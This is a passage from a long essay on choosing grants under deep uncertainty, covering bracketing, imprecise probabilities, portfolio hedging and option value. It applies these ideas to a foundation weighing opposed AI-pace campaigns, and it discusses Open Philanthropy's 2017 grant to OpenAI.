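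The comparison with the fellowships also assumes that the fellowships do good under every probability. If DiGiovanni is right, the trustees are as clueless about the fellowships as about the campaigns. He thinks the same is true of saving the money for later, though others dispute this. If he is right about both, the trustees would need another reason to object to the split. One is that paying two campaigns to cancel each other out wastes money that could relieve visible suffering, which most people think is wrong.

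### Bracketing

Clifton and others have developed a method called bracketing for making choices despite cluelessness. A person sets aside the effects they cannot weigh and decides based on the rest. They treat the effects they set aside as giving no usable reason for or against the action, without assuming that those effects cancel out or making any other claim about what they add up to.

The result depends on how one divides up the effects, and one natural way is by the people affected. In bottom-up bracketing, the decision-maker asks which option is better for each person, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the decision-maker looks for the largest group of people for whom the total effect is clear, and chooses the option that is better for that group.

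Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose an action gives 10 units of good to either Ann or Bob and takes 5 from the other, and nobody can say who will gain. It also takes 1 unit from Carol for certain. The effects on Ann and Bob are each unclear, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Carol's loss and rejects the action. But the three of them together gain 4 units for certain, so top-down bracketing accepts it. The anonymous author "Impartial Partially", who shared second prize with Vinding, defends the bottom-up method on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. DiGiovanni says the essay moved him towards that view.

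Either method would probably count against funding both campaigns. If the trustees can't tell whether a change in the pace of AI would be good for anyone in particular, they set its effects aside. They then consider only the people whom the $10 million could clearly have helped in some other way, such as patients whose hospital would have been safer from cyberattack if the fellows had worked on its computers. Those patients are worse off if the money goes to the campaigns. Bracketing reaches this result even when the trustees don't know how much the campaigns cancel each other out, because it sets aside any remaining change in pace. In that case it supports the netting argument more firmly than maximality does.

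The same reasoning counts against funding A or B alone, so a funder who used bracketing might stop trying to influence the pace of AI altogether. DiGiovanni notes that people who accept bracketing should arguably concentrate on causes with near-term benefits. There could be exceptions, since a 90-year-old with a fatal illness that only advanced AI could cure might clearly be better off with faster development. If the effect on everyone else were unclear, bottom-up bracketing would count her interests in favour of A, and many people would find it odd to let them decide the matter. An even split that left the pace unchanged would not help her.

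Bracketing also has problems. Mogensen points out that the result can depend on how one identifies people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would have a particular level of welfare under one option, the other option may be certain to be worse for Twiggy, even though nobody knows who that is. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing will give much guidance, because a donation for bed nets is good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody can weigh the two groups against each other. The same difficulty may apply to the patients' claim on the $10 million, since a safer hospital also changes who is alive centuries from now.

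## When does a mix of doubtful interventions leave a gain under every probability?

The campaigns for faster and slower AI leave nothing behind when they cancel. Adam Elga's two bets, from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), do leave something. Each wins $15 or loses $10, one winning if a claim H is false and the other if it is true. If *p* is the probability of H, the expected values in dollars are

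bet against H: 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*

bet on H: 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10.

Suppose *p* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, a slightly wider range than Elga's own, which stops at 0.8.

| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | 12.50 | 2.50 | −7.50 |
| Bet on H | −7.50 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither bet is robustly positive, since each has a negative expected value under some probability in the credal set. Together they pay $5 for certain.

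Taking both bets guarantees $5 because each amounts to a sure gain of $2.50 plus an even bet of $12.50, one on H and the other against it. The even bets cancel and the sure gains remain. Each of the two campaigns is only an even bet minus a cost. A funder who finds a pair like Elga's should still compare it with other grants, because one that offered more than $2.50 for certain at the price of one bet would make both bets unnecessary.

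Any mix that puts between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the stake on each bet has a positive expected value across the whole range. But the hedge is expensive for someone who has a specific probability for H. At *p* = 0.2, the bet against H alone is worth $10 on average, twice as much as the pair.

### A test for any list of grants

A list of interventions contains a robustly positive mix exactly when, under every probability in the credal set, at least one intervention on the list has positive expected value. It can be a different intervention under each probability. This holds if returns are constant, so that twice the money does twice the good, and if the credal set is closed (it includes its own end points) and convex (it includes everything between any two of its members).

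If some probability makes every grant worthless or harmful, it also makes every mix of them worthless or harmful, because the average of numbers that are all zero or negative can't be positive.

The other half follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player wins whatever the other loses, and which later mathematicians extended. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes a cautious choice as a game of this sort against nature, which picks the probability that makes the expected gain as small as possible. Let *Eᵢ*(*p*) be the expected value of intervention *i* per dollar, and let the funder give it a share *wᵢ* of the budget. The mix is worth

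*V*(*w*, *p*) = *w*₁*E*₁(*p*) + … + *wₙEₙ*(*p*)

per dollar. This is linear in the shares and linear in the probabilities, so the theorem applies:

max over *w* of min over *p* of *V*(*w*, *p*) = min over *p* of max over *w* of *V*(*w*, *p*).

On the left, the funder chooses the shares first, and the probability is then set to the worst one for those shares. On the right, the probability is set first and the funder chooses the shares in response. A funder who knows *p* can put everything on the best intervention, so the right-hand side is the value of the best single intervention under the least favourable probability. If that value is above zero, so is the left-hand side, and some mix leaves a gain under every probability.

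With one unknown, as in Elga's case, a graph shows why this works. Each bet's expected value is a straight line, one falling as *p* rises and the other rising. The better bet is worth least where the lines cross, at *p* = 0.5, where both are worth $2.50. With half a stake on each bet, the slopes cancel, so the mix is worth $2.50 whatever *p* is.

Convexity matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the payoffs were reversed, so that each bet wins $10 or loses $15, and a foundation had two advisers, one certain that *p* is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.9. Each adviser would value one bet at $7.50 and the other at −$12.50. Although each sees a good bet, no mix satisfies both, because the first adviser needs more than 62.5 percent of the money on the bet against H and the second needs less than 37.5 percent. A convex set containing 0.1 and 0.9 would also include 0.5, which neither adviser believes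 and where both bets lose money.

Diminishing returns aren't a problem as long as the sums are small, because returns on the first dollars given to each intervention are roughly constant. Thresholds are a bigger problem. If a campaign achieves nothing with less than $4 million, a mix that gives it $2 million wastes that money.

In practice, the test is easiest to use for ruling out mixes. If the trustees find one probability that they consider reasonable and under which nothing on their list does any good, they can stop looking for a combination that works.

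A mix of exact opposites leaves no gain at *p* = 0.5. After subtracting the good that the fellowships would have done, either campaign is worth −0.1 units per $1 million there, and so is any mix of the two. By the netting argument, neither campaign is worth its cost between 0.45 and 0.55, so no mix is either. If the trustees' credal set contains none of those values, it lies entirely on one side of them because it is convex, and one campaign alone is robustly positive. Mixing exact opposites therefore never produces a robust gain that one of them could not produce alone.

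Suppose instead that each of two grants does *g* units of good per $1 million in the state it suits and *l* units of harm in the other, and that each $1 million has an opportunity cost of *c* units. An even split is then worth (*g* − *l*)/2 − *c* per $1 million in either state. Elga's bets leave a gain because *g* is larger than *l*. Bets on different states, such as alignment research and preparations for a halt, easily leave a gain because *l* is close to zero.

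### A taste for mixing

Even when a robustly positive mix exists, some people may have no reason to prefer it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the preference for mixing its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They start from a two-urn version of Ellsberg's puzzle. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, the other holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays $100. People again prefer the urn with the known proportion, whichever colour they bet on.

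Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for the unknown urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. This is maxmin expected utility, the rule called Γ-maxmin above. If the share of black balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the known urn. But half a ticket on black and half on red pays $50 whichever ball is drawn. Someone who follows the rule will prefer this mixture to a bet on either colour alone, while someone who thinks the chance of black is exactly one half will value all three equally.

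The theory states this taste as an axiom called uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this captures hedging. Under a classical axiom, combining two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing, because an uncertain one might hedge only one of the two. They prove that preferences satisfy these two axioms and three more familiar ones exactly when they fit the maxmin rule for some closed, convex set of probabilities, the same kind of set that the test for mixes needs.

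However, uncertainty aversion only compares a mixture with the options in it, and only when those options are equally good. It therefore doesn't favor an even split between the two campaigns over the fellowships. The theorem also describes a consistent way to choose without showing that a foundation ought to choose that way.

A mix of risky options can pay more than an option with a certain payoff, whatever the outcome. Troffaes considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent, and six options. One pays 2.35 for certain, and the maxmin rule selects it. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. Troffaes compares the options individually, but someone who could divide the stake would do better by putting 80 percent on the 3-and-2 option and 20 percent on the 0-and-4 option. That mix pays 2.4 on heads (0.8 × 3) and 2.4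 on tails (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4).

Maximality permits the sure 2.35 because no other single option beats it under every probability. E-admissibility, the rule that Thornley recommends, excludes it because it is not the best option under any probability. Under each probability, some other option is worth more than 2.35, so by the minimax theorem a single mix of options is worth more than 2.35 under all of them. The trustees can also compare a mix with the fellowships, rather than with doing nothing, by subtracting the fellowships' value from that of each grant before applying the test.

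### Grants judged one at a time

Elga uses the two bets to argue that a perfectly rational person never has a credal set, which is a stronger claim than that mixing is valuable. His reason is that maximality and similar rules would let someone with a credal set refuse both bets.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. A person whose range for H is 10 to 80 percent could bet as though the probability were the midpoint, 45 percent. But that person would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, even though the view began by denying that the evidence supports any exact number. Another repair lets each choice narrow the range, but then someone who puts on a rain poncho must become confident of rain without having learned anything about the weather. A ban on bad sequences of choices would treat someone who has just refused one bet differently from someone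 who was never offered it, even though the remaining bet has the same consequences for both.

Philosophers still disagree about Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that its assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Grilo (2026) strongly agrees with Elga in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post that shares Elga's paper with a new audience.

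Elga later withdrew part of his case, accepting in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) that it fails against the maxmin rule. With *p* between 0.1 and 0.9, a person who has already taken the bet against H faces a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and adding the bet on H raises this to $5. A person who has refused the bet against H will also refuse the bet on H, since its lowest expected value by itself is −$7.50. Someone who foresees both of these choices compares $5 with nothing and takes both bets. A drawback of the rule is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

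Even a careful foundation board will turn down both halves of a good pair, perhaps at meetings six months apart, if it asks whether each grant is robustly positive by itself. Judging the whole year's grants together would keep the board from paying for both campaigns and would also let it find the pair.

### Three causes at once

Elga's bets depend on one unknown, but real grants affect several things at once. Michael St. Jules's 2020 essay, *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, gives the best-known example of a mix that helps all of them. He imagines a charity that helps poor people, one that helps farmed animals and one that helps wild animals. Saving human lives may increase meat-eating and change wild habitats, so the first charity could do more harm than good. The table gives his illustrative ranges for the expected value of one unit of money.

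| Use of the money | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Mix of 1, 4 and 5 units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

No single charity is certain to help in every column, but the mix is. In the worst case for farmed animals, global health takes away 300, four units for farmed animals add 400, and five units for wild animals take away 50, which leaves a gain of 50. Any mix of only two charities could harm one of the groups. St. Jules concludes that a person who accepts these ranges shouldn't do nothing, because the mix is better for everyone in expectation. He also prefers robustly positive portfolios to others, but calls this more of a personal preference than a requirement.

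Readers corrected three figures, none of which affects the conclusion, because it depends on the lower ends of the ranges. Michael Wiebe pointed out that the mix uses 10 units of money, where St. Jules had written 6. Vasco Grilo found that one statement of the global health range went up to 100 for farmed animals instead of 50, and that a sum should have been 300, not 450. Wiebe also suggested using two causes instead of three. St. Jules thought that two would wrongly suggest that every grant needs a partner to offset its particular harm, when a larger set of grants can offset the harms together.

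A less technical example in the essay is about food prices. If an intervention makes fish more expensive, people may eat more chicken, and vice versa. Suppose each intervention cuts consumption of its own target by 10 percent and raises consumption of the other by 4 percent. Either one alone might do harm, depending on which animals suffer more, but together they cut consumption of both by about 6 percent.

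These are ranges of expected value, so a robustly positive mix can still turn out badly. When a reader raised this worry, St. Jules replied that a positive expected effect on each group was enough for his purposes. Someone who also wants to limit the chance of a bad outcome needs a further rule.

### If everything fits on one scale

Nicolas Macé raised the most important objection in June 2025, in a comment on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*. If the three columns use the same unit, so that a funder can add them up, the existence of the mix shows that at least one of the charities is already safe by itself. The proof takes two lines. Let *wᵢ* be the money given to charity *i*, and let *aᵢⱼ* be its worst-case effect on group *j*. If the mix harms no group even in the worst case, then

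Σᵢ *wᵢ* (Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ*) ≥ 0.

At least one of the sums in brackets must then be zero or more, and the charity it belongs to does no net harm even in the worst case.

In St. Jules's example, that charity is the one for wild animals. The worst-case totals per unit of money are −250 for global health, −10 for farmed animals and 80 for wild animals. Ten units spent on wild animals alone would do at least 800 units of good, while the mix guarantees only 110. On a single scale, the mix gives up most of the guaranteed benefit to avoid small losses to people and farmed animals. Macé also asks how anyone could know that the wild animal charity is safe. A clueless funder has no such charity, and so can't build the mix either.

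The objection is a special case of the minimax condition. When the ranges are independent, every grant could be at its worst at the same time. The condition then requires at least one grant to have positive value even at its worst, which means that grant always has positive value.

St. Jules conceded the point for cases where the columns can be added, but defended hedging in two others. One is when there is no common scale, for example because nobody knows how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. Averaging over the possibilities may not settle the comparison. Suppose a chicken's pain is equally likely to count ten times as much as a person's or a tenth as much. On average, the chicken's pain is then worth 5.05 times the person's if human pain is the unit, but the person's is worth 5.05 times the chicken's if chicken pain is the unit. St. Jules mentions puzzles like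 this, where the answer depends on the funder's choice of unit, as a possible reason not to add the columns.

Grilo asked in April 2026 whether the problem goes away for someone with precise probabilities who believes that only pleasure and pain matter. St. Jules thought not, because one could use several reference points even for pleasure and pain. He acknowledged in 2021 that his framework doesn't handle moral uncertainty well, since it effectively assumes one way of setting the scales. The mix protects every group only if the charities' effects on that group are comparable.

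His other defence concerns effects that depend on each other. Two interventions might each be worth anything from −1 to 2 but always add up to 1, because whatever makes one bad makes the other good. He called such an exact match unrealistic. Elga's bets have the same structure, with each worth between −7.50 and 12.50 and the pair worth exactly 5. A funder who knew only the two ranges and treated them as independent would calculate a worst case of −15 for the pair and reject it. Looking only at the ranges can therefore lead a funder to miss a good hedge, so it is better to ask what both grants would do in the same world.

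### Two grants for overseeing AI

In the AI debate, the pair most like St. Jules's charities is central oversight of powerful models and independent checks on the overseers. The table gives made-up ranges for the expected good each does per $1 million against three dangers: misalignment (AI systems with goals nobody intended), misuse by people, and concentration of power.

| Use of $1 million | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
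|---|---|---|---|
| Central oversight | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 | −4 to −1 |
| Checks on the overseers | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | 5 to 8 |
| Both ($2 million) | 0 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 7 |

Oversight reduces the two dangers from models but makes it easier to seize power. Courts and auditors make seizing power harder but may slow the overseers down. If each intervention gets $1 million, no column is negative, though the gain on misalignment could be zero.

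A slightly larger share for oversight makes every column positive. If the trustees spend $10 million in total, oversight must get more than $5 million to guarantee a gain on misalignment and less than about $5.56 million to guarantee a gain on power. With $5.25 million for oversight and $4.75 million for the checks, the lowest values are 0.5, 11 and 2.75.

If a unit has the same value in every column, Macé's objection applies. The checks alone are worth at least 3 units per $1 million (5 − 1 − 1), while oversight alone might be worth nothing (1 + 3 − 4). Spending all $10 million on the checks guarantees at least 30 units, twice what an even split guarantees, so trustees who accept equal weights and worry about the worst case have no reason to fund the mix.

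But they may not know how much a unit less of misalignment risk is worth compared with a unit less of the other two. Suppose it counts *m* times as much, and *m* could be anything from 0.5 to 6. The lowest value of $1 million is then

oversight: *m* + 3 − 4 = *m* − 1

checks: −*m* − 1 + 5 = 4 − *m*.

Oversight could do harm if *m* is below 1, and the checks could do harm if *m* is above 4. Funding both does at least 3 units of good for $2 million, whatever *m* is. The weight *m* has the same role as the probability in Elga's bets. At least one of the grants is worth funding at every value of *m*, so a mix is safe for all of them. If the trustees thought harder about their values and could rule out anything above 3.5, the checks alone would be robustly positive again. Working out what they care about might then cost less than hedging.

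The ranges may also be linked, because both grants' effects on power depend on how likely somebody is to attempt a takeover. If an attempt is likely, oversight may do 4 units of harm on power and the checks 8 units of good. If it is unlikely, the figures may be 1 and 5. The pair then does a net 4 units of good on power in either case, instead of somewhere between 1 and 7, and oversight could safely receive up to about $6.67 million of the $10 million. St. Jules observes that a mix that is safe when the ranges are independent stays safe when they are linked, and that further mixes may become safe too.

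### What breaks such results

The most serious weakness is that the table may omit a column. Suppose each AI grant could also change relations with China, by anything from −1 to 1 unit per $1 million. An even split could then do harm in that column, and changing the shares would not prevent it. The trustees would need another grant with a guaranteed gain there, and that grant would have side effects of its own. St. Jules's example avoids this regress because he lists three groups and gives each a charity that is certain to help it in expectation. A reader objected in 2025 that he could not think of any intervention that is definitely positive in the long run, and that he would replace the essay's numbers with question marks. St. Jules answered that the example was only an illustration, and that he had not specified how far into the future its groups extend. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness,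 nobody can list every column.

Small errors in the ranges can remove a mix's guaranteed gain. In St. Jules's portfolio, nine of the ten units go to animals, and each of those nine might do up to 10 units of harm to people. If the true limit were 12, a small change in a table where some ranges are hundreds of units wide, people could lose 8 units overall (100 − 9 × 12). The AI example is also sensitive to small changes. If the checks could do 1.25 units of harm on misalignment per $1 million instead of 1, no division of the money would guarantee a gain in all three columns. A funder should therefore find out which number the result depends on most and research it first.

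A commenter called Pagw tried the method with real figures in 2020 and met a harder version of this problem. He asked how much someone who pays to save a human life from malaria would have to give The Humane League, which campaigns to get hens out of cages, to offset the harm from the extra meat and eggs the saved person would eat. Taking pessimistic values, he assumed that the person would live another 60 years, with 10 farmed animals alive at any time to feed them. An evaluator estimated that a dollar moves hens from cages to barns for 10 hen-years, and Pagw guessed that this is a tenth as good as sparing the hens farm life. The donor would then have to give 60 × 10 / (10 × 0.1) = $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the life.

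St. Jules liked the approach but worried that the cage-free campaigns could themselves do harm, at least in the short run, because more hens die on farms without cages. If so, a larger donation would do more harm. He suggested looking for a safer offset, such as more humane slaughter. Pagw had calculated how large the hedge should be but had only guessed whether it would help or harm. A foundation that offsets one doubtful AI grant with another could make the same mistake.

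On some moral views, certain harms can't be offset. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* notes that if breaking a moral rule is wrong however much good comes of it, a portfolio that includes the violation is wrong too. A trustee who thinks it is always wrong to help anyone gain unchecked power won't be satisfied by a second grant that makes such power less likely on average.

The calculation also assumes that neither grant changes what the other can do. Linked ranges don't break this assumption, because they only mean that both effects depend on the same fact about the world. But overseers with strong enough legal powers could refuse to let the auditors in. If that cut the benefit of the checks to 2 units per $1 million, while oversight still did up to 4 units of harm, an even split could make concentration of power worse. Alternatively, auditors may achieve little without a central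 body to audit, and the 3 guaranteed units from funding the checks alone would then disappear. The trustees can't learn which of these is true by adding up two separate forecasts. They have to ask what the auditors would be able to see and do once the overseers are in place, and write the answer into the terms of the oversight grant before they pay it.

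## Can backing both sides buy useful options?

So far, the trustees have had to decide all their grants at once. If they can come back a year later to drop one campaign and expand the other, two opposed grants don't necessarily cancel out. Each small early grant may then work like an option, which is a right to do something later without having to do it. Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information.

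### The case for waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to judge an irreversible project when better information about its consequences will arrive later. They showed that the chance to learn strengthens the case for postponing the project, and called this added benefit of waiting quasi-option value. It depends only on average outcomes, so it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

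Suppose clearing a forest earns $2 million this year. After that, the farmland will be worth either $30 million more than the forest (a 60 percent chance) or $30 million less (40 percent). Clearing at once is worth 2 + 18 − 12 = $8 million on average. An owner who waits a year, learns which it is, and clears only if the farmland is better gets an average of 0.6 × 30 = $18 million. Waiting without learning would be worth only 18 − 12 = $6 million, so learning adds $12 million, which is the quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, prefers to count only the $10 million gain over clearing at once, the best choice available without learning.

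Under either definition, the owner should still clear the forest at once if the first year's income is above $12 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversible projects can be worth starting immediately, even when more information is coming.

For the trustees, this is mainly an argument for funding neither campaign yet, since holding on to the money keeps both choices open. It becomes an argument for funding both only if the campaigns themselves produce the information, which Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds enough oil to sell. But biologists can search a forest for medicinal plants without cutting anything down. Fisher and Hanemann think that most decisions about developing land are more like the forest example. When a trial is necessary, they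 add, it should involve only as much development as it takes to get the information.

The gain from waiting can also be small compared with the gain from better estimates of ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. They found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

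### Rival prototypes and the straddle

The best-known argument for funding several rival efforts at once comes from military research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design and a 60 percent chance of proving to be a poor one. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The air force finishes only one aircraft, and picks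 a good design if it has one. Nelson also supposed that each month of delay costs $1 million.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

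The second prototype is worth more than it costs because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Trying designs in turn is cheapest if time doesn't matter, because the air force can stop as soon as it finds a good one. A funder who thinks two grants might each be worth expanding should therefore ask whether there is time to try one first.

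But the prototypes don't work against each other, as opposing campaigns do. The air force can store an aircraft it rejects, but a campaign the trustees reject will already have lobbied for a year. A test flight also shows the air force what it needs to know, while a year of lobbying probably won't do that for the trustees.

In finance, a straddle comes closer to the trustees' position, because its two halves are opposed. An investor pays for the right to buy a share and the right to sell one, both at $100 on the same date. Suppose each right costs $5. If the share ends at $130, the right to buy earns $30 and the investor makes $20 after costs. If it ends at $70, the right to sell earns the same $30. The investor loses money only if the share ends between $90 and $110, and never loses more than $10.

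The investor's rights to buy and to sell do not cancel, because the investor can let the losing one lapse. A grant to the wrong campaign can't be dropped as harmlessly, because its effect on the pace of AI remains. The trustees can imitate a straddle only if they keep their early grants small and can still withhold most of the money.

### Two seeds and a signal

Suppose the trustees give A and B $1 million each, as seeds. Over the next year they receive a signal about whether faster AI helps or harms, which is right with probability *q*. They then spend $10 million on the side it favours. If the signal was right, they value the result at $30 million, and if it was wrong, at −$30 million. They begin with no lean either way, and the two seeds' effects on the pace cancel. The plan's expected value, in millions of dollars, is

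30*q* − 30(1 − *q*) − 12 = 30(2*q* − 1) − 12.

At *q* = 0.8 this is $6 million, and at *q* = 0.7 it is zero. Putting the $10 million on one side without a signal would lose $10 million on average, so the option can be valuable even though the effects of the seed funding cancel out.

The seed money has already been spent by the time the signal arrives, so the trustees should then compare only the last $10 million with what it can achieve. Spending it makes sense if *q* is above two-thirds. If *q* is 0.6, they should keep the $10 million and accept the loss of the seed money.

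But this plan's value comes from the signal, and the trustees may be able to get one more cheaply. A $1 million study with the same accuracy would make the plan worth 30(2*q* − 1) − 11, which is $1 million more at every value of *q*. A study also avoids the risk that one seed succeeds while the other fails, which would move the pace at random.

Seeding both sides is therefore worthwhile only if it does something a study cannot. The grants might teach trustees more. For example, a small campaign for slower AI might show that legislators respond by subsidising faster AI, which trustees could not have learned from reading. That would be valuable if they already knew which pace was better, but learning how to slow AI down would not help them much in deciding whether to do so.

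Seed funding may instead preserve a capacity that nobody could build in time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, describes the same choice. A company that waits stays flexible but gains no ability of its own, while one that runs a pilot gains company-specific knowledge and can still decide later whether to deploy fully.

For instance, suppose the trustees learn nothing from the seeds, so they need the study as well. With *q* = 0.8, the signal is worth $8 million (18 − 10) if they can act on it. If they fund only the study, they must build the chosen campaign from scratch, with a chance *t* of finishing before the decision that matters. This plan is worth 8*t* − 1 million dollars. Funding the study and both seeds is worth $5 million (8 − 3), because either campaign is ready to expand. The seeds are therefore worth buying if *t* is below 75 percent.

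That could be true of specialised teams, such as engineers who can check whether data centres have obeyed a limit on training. It is less plausible for campaigns about the pace of AI, which already have other donors on both sides and will probably still exist next year.

### When the trustees could use what they learned

The information must also arrive in time to be useful. If a year's delay reduces what the later $10 million can achieve by a third, the seeding plan at *q* = 0.8 only breaks even. The OECD chapter notes that waiting to act on climate change avoids wasting money on unnecessary controls, but lets the damage grow if warming is real. Neither the spending nor the damage can be undone. Trustees deciding whether to delay on AI face the same two kinds of loss, and they have less idea how long they can wait.

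The trustees also have to be able to stop funding the losing side. Suppose they follow the signal but keep giving that side some money. At *q* = 0.8, each $1 million they give it costs them $2.8 million, which is the $1 million itself plus $1.8 million of expected good that it undoes on the winning side. The plan's whole $6 million gain disappears if the losing side keeps a little over $2.1 million, about a fifth of what the winning side gets.

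The seed grants also should not cause changes that last after the money stops. A $1 million grant could help pass a law that later legislators find hard to repeal, or persuade other donors that a group is trustworthy. The effects of the two grants might cancel out, but the trustees have no particular reason to expect that. If a seed grant has large permanent effects, the trustees have already made part of the decision they meant to postpone.

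### Why funders don't stop

An option on a project is valuable because the funder can abandon the project. Paying in instalments achieves nothing if the funder always pays the next one. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often forget this when they call an investment an option. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, cannot change that price, and knows when the option expires. Managers of a research project have no market price to check, can keep improving the project, and can ask for another year.

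Part of the difficulty is what Adner and Levinthal call the impossibility of proving failure. Success can show that a project works, but a bad result never proves that it would fail with more time, a different method or another market. A campaign group that loses one vote can likewise say, often truthfully, that it has learned from the defeat and that the next legislature will be more favourable. Trustees looking for a reason to stop would therefore hear reasons to continue from the people who know most about the campaign.

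Those people have a great deal at stake. Adner and Levinthal distinguish between executives, who hold an option on a project, and its managers, who in effect are the option. An executive with many projects can close one easily, but its manager may lose a career. At one technology company they visited, staff had a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that kept going. In a foundation, the programme officer who chose the campaign for speed would have to recommend closing it, and the campaign's employees might have moved house to take their jobs. A public reversal might also embarrass the board and make other groups wary of taking the foundation's money.

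Formal checkpoints are of limited help in stopping projects. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied the handset maker Sony Ericsson, where each innovation project had to pass a series of reviews to receive more money. Early on, uncertainty made a project's business case hard to disprove. Later, when better information was available, people concentrated on finishing the project and rarely updated the case. When someone revised it downwards, the project attracted more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company.

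Foundations may have more trouble than companies. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), a reply to these worries in *Academy of Management Review*, argues that such escalation is likely mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. This is somewhat reassuring for businesses but not for charitable foundations, which have no shareholders to complain and no falling profits to show that something is wrong.

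As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal suggest setting rigid rules in advance. Before paying either seed grant, the trustees could write down what evidence would end each one and on what date. They could give the decision to someone who did not choose the grants, and promise departing grantees six months' pay so that stopping is less cruel. Rigid rules can force a funder to close a project that has failed at its original purpose but discovered something better. For opposing campaigns this drawback seems acceptable, because a campaign for slowing AI that switches to another cause no longer belongs to the pair the trustees set out to test.

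### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. The money came as $10 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

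The grant worked against some of the funder's other work, though the funder hadn't planned it as half of a pair. OpenAI mostly advanced the state of the art, while Open Philanthropy was also paying people to study the dangers of doing so. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years to that institute, an alignment research group, in October. If faster progress leaves such researchers less time, the OpenAI grant's effect on pace undid part of the smaller grant.

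Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably beneficial by itself, but it based its case on the partnership. It expected that a few companies doing leading research would strongly influence how people handled the risks, and it wanted to be close to one of them. It also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, and thought working with OpenAI would leave it better able to respond to many possible futures than backing any single line of research would. This is an argument from option value, although the page doesn't use the term. OpenAI had at first wanted to distribute AI widely, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might either reduce the risks or increase them.

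Open Philanthropy's plan included a way to stop, with an informal review of the grant each year and a more thorough one after three years. At that point it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI to become one. The second half of that test would be hard to fail, because an organisation can improve while still doing harm, and a funder with a seat on its board can usually point to some improvement.

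The people judging the option also had personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the same page. They may have given it better information than an outsider could get, but they would also have made it more painful to give up the option.

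Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought the grant's money mattered less than its endorsement of OpenAI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was giving up a board seat in exchange for acceptance as a safety project. If he was right, the end of the grant could not undo its most important effect.

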